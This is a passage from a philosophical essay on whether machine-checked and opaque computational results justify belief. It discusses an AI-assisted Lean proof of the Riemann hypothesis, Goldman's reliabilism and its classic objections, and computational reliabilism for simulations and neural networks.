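The same thing can happen in research papers. OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared one lemma in the written proof with the corresponding Lean code. The written lemma bounds the size of one function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version uses m + 5. If that other function oscillates rapidly, the extra derivative can be far larger than the others, so the Lean bound is weaker, though still strong enough for the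 rest of the Lean proof. Elsewhere, the Lean code uses a different bound on the fluid's pressure and a different argument for it.

They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not say that OpenAI's prose proof is wrong. Their point is about the rest of the paper. The Lean code never proved the four-derivative bound, for example, so a mathematician who wanted to use that bound in her own work would have to check the paper's argument herself or rely on someone who had.

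Smaller steps make such substitutions easier to notice. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a system that splits a proof in Euclidean geometry into parts and formalizes each one separately, so that the Lean proof has to follow the original. *FaithSieve* (2026) warns that even then, a powerful prover may prove a stronger claim than a step requires and so miss an error in that step. Someone also has to check that each Lean statement matches the step it is supposed to represent.

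Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation faces a deeper obstacle, because it requires a machine to resolve ambiguities in mathematical prose. They show that resolving them is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no program can solve. However, this result concerns all possible texts. A careful reader can often establish that a particular translation is faithful, just as programmers often prove that a particular program stops.

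### Which parts are deductive and which are empirical

Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of the Lean checks relies on several claims, and they have different kinds of support.

| Claim | Kind of support |
| --- | --- |
| The hypothesis follows from the axioms | Deductive, if the exported file is a valid proof |
| The axioms are acceptable | A priori but unproved; most mathematicians accept principles at least as strong |
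| The Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis | A priori for someone who works through the definitions; other people's word for everyone else |
| The checkers accept only valid proofs | Formal proofs, relative to set theory, for con-leche and con-ron; inspection and experience for the others |
| Computers ran the checkers and they accepted the file | Empirical |

The first claim contains all the mathematics of the proof. If the file is a valid proof, the hypothesis follows from the axioms with certainty, whatever happened on anyone's computer. The last claim is that we have such a file, and Tymoczko was right about this one. Nobody has surveyed the 17 million lines, so anyone who believes they form a valid proof relies on observations of machines.

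Empirical evidence also bears on the third claim. Head Topics reports that Sutherland investigated whether the proof could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. Root.cz adds that people have confirmed some of the hypothesis's specific consequences for prime numbers by computer. A statement that was accidentally too weak would probably not have those consequences, so this is a reasonably severe test for a mistake that finding a proof can't reveal.

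Most people have not run any of these checks and rely on reports of them, though they have many reports to choose from. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, and Sutherland published that file with instructions for checking it. He and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run their checks, but anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the fastest check without it.

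The empirical part of this justification differs from the earlier empirical support for the hypothesis. Platt and Trudgian's calculation did not rule out a counterexample beyond the zeros they checked. The new observations concern whether a particular file passes a test. If that file is a valid proof, there is no counterexample at any height.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

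A proof checker's verdict doesn't explain why a theorem is true. If a student knows only that Lean accepted a proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 for x ≥ −1, she can be certain, for practical purposes, that the theorem is true. But she may have no idea whether p(x) is still at least 0 just below −1. The factorization (x − 1)²(x + 1) would show her that it isn't. Since (x − 1)² can't be negative, the sign of p(x) depends on x + 1, and p(x) is negative for every x below −1.

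When Alpöge announced his proof, he was partly in the first student's position. He had guided the approach, but he wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end and that he had not mastered much of the mathematics. A draft in ordinary prose had passed 250,000 pages, and he considered it unfit to publish. He said he intended to understand the argument and write it up properly.

Some mathematicians thought he should have done so first. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions. Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Maksym Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that this proof does not answer it. Neither complaint is a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

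Twenty-five Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, had made a broader version of the complaint two months earlier in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Proofs used to be a good proxy because a person could rarely find a hard one without learning a great deal, but the Riemann hypothesis shows that a hard proof can now be found without anyone gaining much understanding.

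For some purposes, such as relying on Miller's primality test, it is still enough to know that a theorem is true without knowing why. Alpöge's code also proves the generalized hypothesis that the test depends on, so a pass is now conclusive. A 130-digit number has to pass for every base up to about 180,000.

Understanding matters more to someone who wants to adapt the argument or find a simpler one. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into fourteen components and places most of the difficulty in one estimate about primes. Given that estimate, fairly standard analysis rules out zeros to the right of the critical line, and the symmetry of the zeta function then rules them out on the left. This outline is useful, but it doesn't explain why the estimate holds.

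Rubinstein has tried to explain more of the argument in the style of classical number theory. The second version of his account, dated November 22, is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others, none of which it proves outright. Two more expositions are each well over a thousand pages long. According to Root.cz, AI wrote much of them, and by the start of December nobody had completed an independent human review.

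Formal checking can also help people understand a proof. The Fields medalist Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems, and Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team confirmed the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it before they fully understood it. Scholze described Lean as an assistant that helped them find their way through the "thick jungle" of the argument.

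## Reliabilism and its classic objections

Most people who believe the four color theorem because a proof checker accepted its proof could not explain how the checker works. Reliabilists think the belief is still justified as long as the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs.

Frank Ramsey gave an early reliabilist account of knowledge in work published posthumously in 1931. Goldman developed the version philosophers discuss most, a theory of justification, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He began by arguing against theories that ignore why a person holds a belief. On one such theory, a belief is justified if it cannot be false. But suppose Nelson arrives at a complicated mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning. His belief isn't justified, even though it cannot be false because mathematical truths hold in every possible situation.

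Goldman concluded that the cause of a belief affects whether it is justified. Beliefs are justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which mostly lead to the truth, but not when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalization, which often lead to error.

### Goldman's clauses

The simplest form of the theory has three clauses:

- A belief is justified if it results directly from a reliable process that takes no other beliefs as inputs. Goldman calls such a process belief-independent, and ordinary seeing is an example.
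- A belief that results directly from a belief-dependent process, which does take other beliefs as inputs, is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and the input beliefs are justified.
- No other beliefs are justified.

A process is conditionally reliable if enough of its output beliefs are true when its input beliefs are true. Valid deduction meets this standard perfectly because it never leads from true beliefs to a false one. Someone who shares Fermat's false belief that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime can validly deduce that 2^32 + 1 is prime, but her conclusion is justified only if that belief is justified too.

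These clauses also stop a regress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains that if every justified belief needs another belief as its reason, the chain of reasons must go on forever or run in a circle, unless beliefs can support one another as a group. On Goldman's theory, the chain can end with a perceptual belief, which needs no support from another belief.

Justification comes in degrees on this view. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it at a great distance, because distant glimpses mislead people more often. Goldman left it vague how reliable a process must be, but he required less than 100% reliability, so people can have justified beliefs that are false.

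In a footnote to the paper, Goldman admits a difficulty with long chains of reasoning. Suppose each of twenty inferences preserves truth 95% of the time, independently of the others. Each is reliable enough to pass justification on to the next, but the chance that all twenty preserve truth is only about 36%. Goldman replied that he was describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem. But someone deciding whether to believe the conclusion needs the whole chain to be reliable.

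Goldman also counted only events in the believer's nervous system as part of the belief-forming process. When a user reads on a screen that N is prime, the program's calculations are therefore not part of that process. Other philosophers have dropped this restriction, and computational reliabilism is one recent extension of the theory to computer programs.

### Justification without an explanation

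Goldman wanted to explain justification without using terms that presuppose it. Defining a justified belief as one with good reasons behind it, for example, leaves open what makes a reason good. Goldman's account uses only belief, truth, causation and frequency.

Reliabilism also accounts for forgotten evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) includes a later example of Goldman's, in which Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in a *New York Times* science story. A year later she still believes that broccoli has these benefits, but she has forgotten the story and could not say why she believes this. Her belief still seems justified, and a reliabilist can explain this by how she acquired and kept it.

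An internalist can reply that Sally still has a good reason for her belief, because she knows that what she seems to remember is usually true. But she would have the same reason if she had read the story in an untrustworthy newspaper, and then her belief would seem much less justified. This comparison is persuasive if justification concerns how likely the belief is to be true, but less so if it concerns what Sally can reasonably believe given the evidence she has now.

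Another reason to like the theory is that it allows young children and animals to have justified beliefs. They surely learn things by looking, even though they have no opinions about whether their eyes are reliable. If justification required believers to understand the source of their beliefs, young children and animals would have no justified beliefs.

### The proviso about other processes

The three clauses wrongly imply that a belief can be justified even when the believer ignores good evidence against it. Goldman imagines that Jones accurately remembers being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories. Jones goes on believing what he remembers. His memory is reliable, but his beliefs no longer seem justified.

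Goldman therefore added that a belief from a reliable process is justified only if the believer had no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief if she had also used it. Jones could have thought through what his parents told him, and would then have stopped trusting those memories. This condition allows defeaters, even misleading ones, to remove a belief's justification.

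It is hard to say which processes are available to someone. Goldman meant processes such as recalling evidence and working out its implications, not gathering more evidence. If gathering more counted, almost any belief would be unjustified whenever a search would have turned up evidence against it.

The proviso also has trouble with defeaters that are themselves defeated. Suppose Alice sees a red vase, and a friend tells her it is a white vase under red light. A guard then tells her that the friend plays this trick on everyone. Alice is again justified in believing the vase is red. But trusting the friend is still a process she could use, and if she did, she would give up her belief. Goldman's wording needs a further condition to exclude this process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jack Lyons and Bob Beddor have raised this kind of objection.

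### Norman and Truetemp

The proviso does not obviously help with BonJour's clairvoyant Norman, who has no evidence for or against his power. The objection runs as follows:

1. Norman's belief that the President is in New York comes from a reliable process.
2. Nothing he already knows would make him give up the belief if he thought about it.
3. So on Goldman's theory, the belief is justified.
4. But the belief isn't justified, because Norman has no more reason to trust it than a stray hunch.
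5. So the theory is false.

Keith Lehrer's example of Mr. Truetemp, quoted in Nagel's *Knowledge and Reliability* (2012), replaces clairvoyance with a machine. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. He believes it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer thinks Truetemp surely doesn't know this.

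Goldman later suggested that Norman's belief starts out justified but that a defeater removes the justification. The defeater might be every adult's knowledge that sudden convictions about a stranger's whereabouts are usually wrong. BonJour stipulates that Norman has no evidence against clairvoyance, but it is hard to imagine someone with no experience of hunches. This seems a good reply for ordinary adults, though it would not help with a clairvoyant small child.

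In another reply, Goldman proposed that people judge Norman as they do because they carry mental lists of processes they consider reliable and unreliable. Norman's power sounds like extrasensory perception, which is on many people's unreliable list. But Truetemp's device resembles nothing on either list, and Nagel asks why people would judge Truetemp negatively instead of having no clear reaction.

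Nagel answers that Truetemp is not reliable in the relevant sense. The device only gives him thoughts, which become beliefs only if he accepts them. Someone who uncritically accepts puzzling thoughts that occur to him would often be wrong, even if the thoughts happen to be true in this case. But in Lehrer's story, the device also causes Truetemp to accept the thoughts. If it makes him accept only accurate temperature readings, the whole process is reliable. Nagel grants that the story can be read this way, but thinks people then find it hard to judge whether the belief is justified.

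Other philosophers have added conditions to the theory. Lyons requires non-inferential beliefs to come from a "primal system", which develops through both learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Norman's clairvoyance doesn't qualify if radioactive waste caused it. In Michael Bergmann's version, quoted in Oliveira's *Externalism About Knowledge*, the believer's faculties must function properly, aim at truth and be reliable in the environment for which they were "designed". The device a surgeon secretly implanted in Truetemp arguably fails this test, since his brain has no natural function of producing such beliefs.

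Virtue reliabilists such as Ernest Sosa focus on the believer's competence, a stable disposition to reach the truth. On their view, a person has knowledge when her belief is correct because she exercised that competence. They can therefore say that the surgeon deserves the credit for Truetemp's accuracy. But a competence must be a competence at something, and process reliabilists object that Sosa must either specify the process, which makes his view much like theirs, or leave unclear which beliefs the competence supports.

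None of these changes answers BonJour's main complaint. Suppose Norman's ancestors evolved clairvoyance and he has used it since birth. His power could then be a primal system, a properly functioning faculty and a stable competence. But from his own perspective, he would still have no apparent reason for his belief about the President. BonJour calls it irresponsible to accept such a belief. Zalabardo replies in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that this charge relies on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. The two sides seem to disagree about what justification is for, and adding detail to the Norman example is unlikely to settle that.

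### Victims of a deceiving demon

The new evil demon problem, which Stewart Cohen and others raised in the 1980s, is the reverse of Norman's case because it concerns people who seem justified without being reliable. In the thought experiment, a demon gives people exactly the experiences that we have, although the objects they seem to see don't exist. A woman in this world seems to see a maple tree in good light and believes one is in front of her. Almost all such beliefs in her world are false, so her perception is unreliable and reliabilism implies that her belief isn't justified. But she has the same experiences as we do and reasons just as carefully, so if our beliefs about trees are justified, it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

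Most replies change which world a process must be reliable in. Goldman had considered the reverse case, in which a benevolent demon makes wishful thinking come true. One of his suggestions was that a process justifies beliefs in any imaginary world if it is reliable in ours. Perception is reliable in our world and wishful thinking isn't, so this gives the expected verdict in both demon cases. Juan Comesaña later proposed that "she is justified" has two readings, one about reliability in our world and one about reliability in hers. On this view, the victim is justified in the first sense but not the second.

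Goldman saw a problem with using our world as the standard. A benevolent demon might be about to start granting our wishes, which would make wishful thinking reliable in our world in the long run. He responded that justification depends on which processes we believe to be reliable. This may explain why people call some beliefs justified and others unjustified, but it is a large retreat from the original theory, because believing that a process is reliable doesn't make its results more likely to be true.

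Jarrett Leplin and Peter Graham appeal to normal conditions instead. Leplin calls a process reliable if it would never produce false beliefs under normal conditions, and normal conditions for perception don't include demons. Bergmann's account of proper function gives a similar result, since the victim's eyes and brain work as they should and would be reliable in the environment that suits them. But it is hard to say what makes conditions normal. If the demon had deceived the victim's ancestors for a million years, deception would be normal in her world in at least one sense.

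A few philosophers accept that the victim isn't justified. Timothy Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows, so on his view the victim has less evidence than we do. Duncan Pritchard would say that she has an excuse for her false beliefs. This position has some appeal from the outside, because anyone trying to learn what the victim's world contained would be foolish to rely on her beliefs, however carefully she formed them.

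### The generality problem

The generality problem concerns which process is supposed to be reliable. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happened only once, and only a type of process can be measured by how often it produces true beliefs. These events belong to many types, including using one's eyes, classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (in this case, a window). These types are not equally reliable.

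Conee and Feldman argue roughly like this:

1. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified only if the relevant type of process is reliable.
2. Every belief comes from a process that belongs to many types, and some are much more reliable than others.
3. Reliabilists have no acceptable rule for picking out the relevant type.
4. So their theory doesn't yet imply whether any particular belief is justified.

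A rule for classifying belief-forming processes can make the types too narrow or too broad. If a type is so narrow that it has only one instance, its reliability is 100% when the belief is true and 0% when it is false. If a type is too broad, it groups together beliefs that differ greatly in justification. For instance, a quick glance is enough to justify believing that there is a tree in the yard, but not that the tree has exactly 4,312 leaves.

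Conee and Feldman also require that a rule be principled and that it not bring in another theory in disguise. A reliabilist who recognized only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might get plausible results, but only because the types already sort beliefs by the adequacy of their evidence.

Goldman had noticed the problem and suggested that the relevant process types should accept input beliefs about any subject. This rules out "believing whatever the Pope asserts", so followers of an infallible Pope would not automatically be justified. It would also rule out "believing whatever this program displays". A user who has just installed a highly reliable program and knows nothing about it would gain no justification from the program's accuracy alone.

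William Alston looked to psychology for the relevant type of belief-forming process. He proposed that each belief comes from one function that the mind actually uses to turn experiences into beliefs. Conee and Feldman reply that the mind uses many overlapping functions at once, much as someone who boils a pot of water at sea level is also boiling water and boiling a liquid.

Choosing the most specific function doesn't solve this. Suppose Smith recognizes an elm by the distinctive notches on its leaves. Jones counts the same notches, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. Only elms have leaves that look like this, so the most specific function is perfectly reliable for both of them, even though Jones's belief is absurd.

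James Beebe tried to find a type that is neither too narrow nor too broad. He starts with the broadest type that uses the same information-processing procedure, and divides it whenever a factor affects how often the resulting beliefs are true. Suppose a procedure for recognizing trees is right 90% of the time overall, but 97.5% of the time in daylight, which accounts for four-fifths of cases, and 60% of the time at dusk. Because light affects accuracy, Smith's belief belongs to the daylight type, which isn't divided further by factors that don't affect accuracy, such as the color of her socks.

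Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that the division may go too far. Some of the daylight beliefs are true and others false, and some further description always separates them. Once the rule has divided the beliefs by every such description, each remaining type is either always right or always wrong, so a belief counts as reliably formed exactly when it is true. Lyons tries to avoid this by allowing only psychological variables that affect processing in a lawlike way. This is more promising, because the actual species of a tree is not a psychological variable, but the resulting types are very specific and may be hard to discover.

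Comesaña takes the relevant type to be "believing this claim on the basis of this evidence". He argues that every theory of justification needs some account of what it is to base a belief on evidence, so reliabilists may use one too. Necessary truths cause trouble for this proposal, because if a mathematician believes Fermat's Last Theorem because of a dream, the type "believing Fermat's Last Theorem on the basis of that dream" can never lead to a false belief. Matheson (2015) argues in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* that Comesaña's proposal fails and gives reliabilists new unacceptable verdicts. He also denies that evidentialism, the view that justification depends on how well a person's evidence supports a belief, has a parallel problem.

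*The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson, 2011) treats much of the dispute as an empirical question about whether people agree when they classify processes. Psychologists have found strong agreement in how people classify objects. In one study by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues, at least 530 of 540 answers used the same middle-level word, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". Martin Jönsson later showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how each character had reached theirs. Participants tended to choose the same verbs and to consider a belief justified when they considered the process reliable.

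These findings make the problem less worrying as a problem about ordinary language, but they don't show that the popular classification is the right one for judging a particular belief. If everyone says that Smith "saw" both the tree and how many leaves it had, their agreement doesn't make her estimate of the leaves any better.

Conee and Feldman called the prospects for a solution to the generality problem "worse than bleak". That was probably too strong, since Beebe and Lyons have at least shown how to exclude many irrelevant process types. But nobody has found a rule for picking the relevant type that most philosophers accept.

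### When the believer has evidence of reliability

Suppose Norman writes down his next 200 convictions about where people are, checks them against phone records and news reports, and finds that 190 were right. If he now believes that the President is in New York partly because of this record, he has a reason he can give to anybody, and his belief no longer seems unjustified. The same is true of Truetemp if he compares his thoughts about the temperature with a thermometer for a month and finds that they match.

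Goldman made the same point about the benevolent demon. He thought that if people in that world learned from experience that wishful thinking was reliable, and used this as a premise, their beliefs would be unproblematically justified. An internalist can agree because the believers have access to the evidence, so such cases no longer help to decide between the two theories. The checks in these cases must also be independent. If Norman counted his convictions as correct merely because he had them, he would be using a source's own outputs to certify it, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

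Evidence of reliability doesn't remove the new evil demon problem. The demon's victim can compare what she sees with what she touches, and ask other people, but the demon will make her perception pass every test. She then has excellent evidence that her perception is reliable when it isn't. An internalist will say her beliefs are justified, so her case still counts against simple reliabilism. But she has no practical reason to distrust her senses, because she has no evidence of the deception.

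The generality problem also remains, but in a different form. Bishop (2010) argues in *Why the Generality Problem Is Everybody's Problem* that it affects anyone who justifies a belief by pointing out that the method behind it is reliable. Suppose that Norman was right in 178 of his 180 convictions about people he knew, but in only 12 of his 20 about strangers. He has never met the President, so he has to decide whether to judge his conviction about the President by his overall record of 95% or by his 60% record with strangers.

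Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replied to Bishop that only process reliabilism faces the problem. He seems right about the definition of justification, because an evidentialist can say that Norman should believe whatever his total evidence supports, without naming one relevant type of process. But Norman still has to work out what a mixed record supports. The figure for strangers is more relevant, though with only 20 cases his true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Even so, he should be much less than 95% confident about the President.

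Someone who uses a program to test whether N is prime can face the same difficulty. A program that tries only a fixed set of bases may have been right about every one of a million numbers its user picked at random. That record is excellent evidence about the next number she picks at random, but much weaker evidence about a number a stranger sends her, since the stranger may have built a composite that passes the test for exactly those bases.

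## Judging opaque methods by their results

If a program tests whether numbers are prime using only a fixed set of bases, anyone can find that flaw by reading its code. Reading helps much less with a climate simulation with trillions of steps or a neural network with millions of weights, so people who use such methods have to judge them largely by their results.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) treats such a process as a justification made up of steps, which is opaque to anyone who can't access and check every step. An engineer who knows how a processor works could account for every step of a program that prints "hello world". The same program is opaque to most people who run it, though they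 could learn how it works.

Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person if, given that person's nature, they could not possibly know all its relevant elements. A person checking one step per second would need about 32 years to check a billion steps and more than 31,000 years to check a trillion. A modern graphics chip can perform a trillion steps in less than a second. Such a computation is opaque only in practice, and Humphreys accepted that someone could examine each step if it ran slowly enough. But since nobody has that much time, he concluded that computational science must do without transparency.

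*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks the knowledge. If a bank's program refuses a woman a credit card, she may not know why, though the bank could find out. Müller calls this shallow opacity, and a court order could end it. In standard opacity, the bank's experts don't know either, as often happens with machine learning. In deep opacity, they cannot possibly know, so a court order would not help.

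Even if someone could check every step of a neural network's diagnosis, she would learn only that the computer had multiplied and added correctly. She would still need a reason to think that the network's particular weights lead to correct diagnoses. A simulation's steps are easier to justify because they carry out equations that scientists can defend separately.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek hold that people can reasonably believe a simulation's results without surveying every step. Otherwise, hardly anyone could reasonably believe a weather forecast. Their view, computational reliabilism, applies Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. On this view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it tends to give trustworthy ones.

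Durán and Formanek add one requirement to Goldman's theory, that researchers have reasons for thinking their checks are reliable. For Goldman, a process only has to be reliable, whether or not anyone has a reason to think it is. Durán and Formanek add the requirement because they want to explain why scientists put so much effort into checking simulations. Researchers' reasons may depend on further checks, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. The requirement brings their view closer to internalism and makes it more useful to someone deciding what to believe.

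*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning, and sorts the evidence into three kinds of reliability indicators.

| Kind of indicator | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical performance | How well people have built, tested and maintained the algorithm | Comparing a program's forecasts of a disease with the records of earlier patients |
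| Computer-based scientific practice | How well the algorithm makes use of scientific knowledge and expertise | Building known links between genes, diseases and drugs into a program that searches for treatments |
| Social construction of reliability | How scientists and others debate, test, and accept or reject the outputs | A dispute over which patients a proposed drug might harm |

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether the equations fit the world well enough for the intended use. An epidemic simulation could pass verification and still fail validation because its equations describe the wrong disease.

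Where observations are scarce, researchers can also compare different models, a method called robustness analysis. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of whole populations linked by travel. The simulations gave closely matching times for the epidemic's peak, but the population model predicted an epidemic 5–10% larger because it assumed that people mix more evenly than they do. The match in timing suggests that it doesn't depend on the details that differed between the models, but it isn't evidence about what they had in common, such as their starting conditions.

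A method's history of successes and failures is also evidence of whether to trust it. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no separate safety mechanism to stop an overdose. A hospital that knows this history has reason to worry about any new machine with the same features, even if it has not failed.

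Durán's main example of success is BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a team led by Peter Richardson used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Other doctors warned that the drug might weaken patients' defenses against viruses, and Richardson's team accepted that some patients should not take it. Clinical trials later supported the treatment, and US regulators approved it in 2022.

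By then, however, the trials justified the belief that baricitinib helps, so this is closer to Duede's cases, in which an opaque method suggests a hypothesis that scientists then test by other means. One success is also weak evidence that the system is reliable, because a reader would need to know how many of its other suggestions failed.

### Accuracy on the wrong question

Durán uses a notorious example to argue that accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. Given a random photograph from each group, the network would pick out the criminal's about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. They announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals.

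Durán objects that the network had no connection with any theory of crime, and that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing their data and settings. His conclusion is right, but a more direct reason supports it. The random labels show that the network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime. Wu and Zhang treated the network's good record at sorting photographs into the two sets as a record at recognizing criminals.

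In a well-known experiment, a classifier that labeled pictures as huskies or wolves relied on the snow in the background instead of the animal, so it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. It could have had a perfect score on a collection where every wolf stood in snow and no husky did.

### What transparency adds

Someone who looked at what the classifier was using could have found the problem with the snow without waiting for the classifier to fail. This is the appeal of transparency, the main alternative to computational reliabilism. Transparency justifies an output by showing how the algorithm arrived at it.

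*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes several tools for explaining an opaque program's decisions. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a complicated one's behavior around a single case. If a program decides that a patient has the flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Another tool measures how much each input influenced a decision. It helped explain why a program classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income despite his large capital gains. The main influences were his marital status, relationship and education, not his ethnicity or country of origin.

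Durán and Pozzi raise two objections to relying on such tools. First, a tool that explains an algorithm may itself be wrong or biased, and if users need a second tool to check it, they will need a third to check the second. Second, knowing how a program reached its answer doesn't show that the answer is right. A full account of how Wu and Zhang's network measured mouths and noses, for example, would not make it any better at recognizing criminals.

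The regress is less serious than it sounds, because people can test an explanation without explaining the tool that produced it. If LIME indicates that a classifier relied on snow, a researcher can edit the snow out of the picture and see whether the answer changes. The other objection is stronger, but it applies only to using transparency to justify an output, and transparency can also reveal reasons to distrust one. For example, someone who wants to use a classifier in summer has less reason to trust its track record after learning that it depends on snow. Users of opaque methods therefore have good reason to want both a track record and whatever explanation they can get.

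### Critics of computational reliabilism

Durán gives no rule for weighing reliability indicators against each other, such as a good test result against a poor fit to theory. He and Pozzi concede that users rarely have all the relevant indicators, so users may give too much weight to the few they have. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, points out that advocates of computational reliabilism use it to get around opacity, to justify beliefs about how reliable a computational process is, and to reassure people that they can trust the process. It is best suited to the second purpose. An excellent record doesn't make a network less opaque, and whether anyone can trust the network depends on what trust requires.

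Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that science requires trust in people. Researchers constantly depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, so they trust those colleagues to be honest and careful, and hold them responsible if they are not. This trust extends to ordinary instruments, because a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the engineers who do. But when an AI system is essentially opaque, nobody understands it well enough to take full responsibility for it.

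Koskinen gives the example of an adversarial patch, a printed image designed to fool image classifiers. To a person it looks like a small jumble of colors, but classifiers label any scene that contains it as a toaster. It is not entirely clear why this works. Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque systems, but objects that they ignore responsibility and treat trust as if it were reliance.

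In their later paper, Durán and Pozzi do separate the two and offer computational reliabilism only as an account of reliance, which is enough for deciding whether to believe an output. Koskinen's point is stronger when a system's design involves value judgments. For example, the developers of a cancer screening program must balance missed cancers against false alarms, and somebody should be accountable for the balance they choose. But they can measure both kinds of error and defend the balance without knowing how the network works internally.

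*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* makes a moral objection to the reliabilist view. A reliable process may justify a belief without justifying what people do with it, so high-stakes uses also require sound human procedures around the machine's outputs. If a program is right about 95% of the suspects it identifies, it is reasonable to be 95% confident in each identification. But a court that convicted people on that basis alone would convict one innocent person for every nineteen guilty ones. Durán and Pozzi agree that a judge should not sentence anybody on the strength of such a program, however accurate it is. The objection therefore limits what reliabilism can justify, but doesn't refute it.

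### One serious error

Humphreys argued that one sufficiently bad error can be a reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if it hardly changes the algorithm's record. Durán gives the example of a face recognition program that has an excellent record but places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. If reliability is measured only by how often the program is right, this error barely affects it.

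*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that the right response to an error depends on its cause. If it was a random fault, it will probably not recur when the program runs again under similar conditions, and users can keep their opinion of the program. If conditions have changed, they should suspend judgment until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program. If they relied on the wrong indicator, they should replace it with a better one. If an indicator was missing, scientists and other users have to find the gap through debate and cross-checking.

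NarxCare, a US system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, illustrates the last case. It wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were under her name, a possibility that nobody who assessed the system had considered.

Durán's rerun test can detect a temporary hardware fault, but not much else. Many programs always give the same output for the same input, so seeing the same error twice doesn't show whether it affects one case or thousands. Finding out which other cases resemble the one that failed is more informative. If NarxCare had made one such error in 30,000 cases, its overall error rate would barely change, but someone who knew the cause would have good reason to doubt its scores for other pet owners. Humphreys is therefore right that one error can matter far more than its frequency suggests, both because of the harm it does and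 because of what people can learn from it.

### How far a track record reaches

Suppose a method has been right in all of n trials. If its true error rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a record is

(1 − p)^n.

If a method has error rate p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without an error, we can have 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. This limit is 1% for 300 trials and 0.01% for 30,000. A single error raises these limits to about 1.6% and 0.016%.

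Here, 95% confidence means that a method with an error rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so well. It doesn't automatically mean that the error rate is 95% likely to be below the limit. That would follow if every error rate had been equally likely beforehand, but someone with good reason to distrust the method should be less confident.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are representative of the cases people will use the method for, that someone scored the answers correctly, and that the method stays the same. When a company updates its model, the old version's record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

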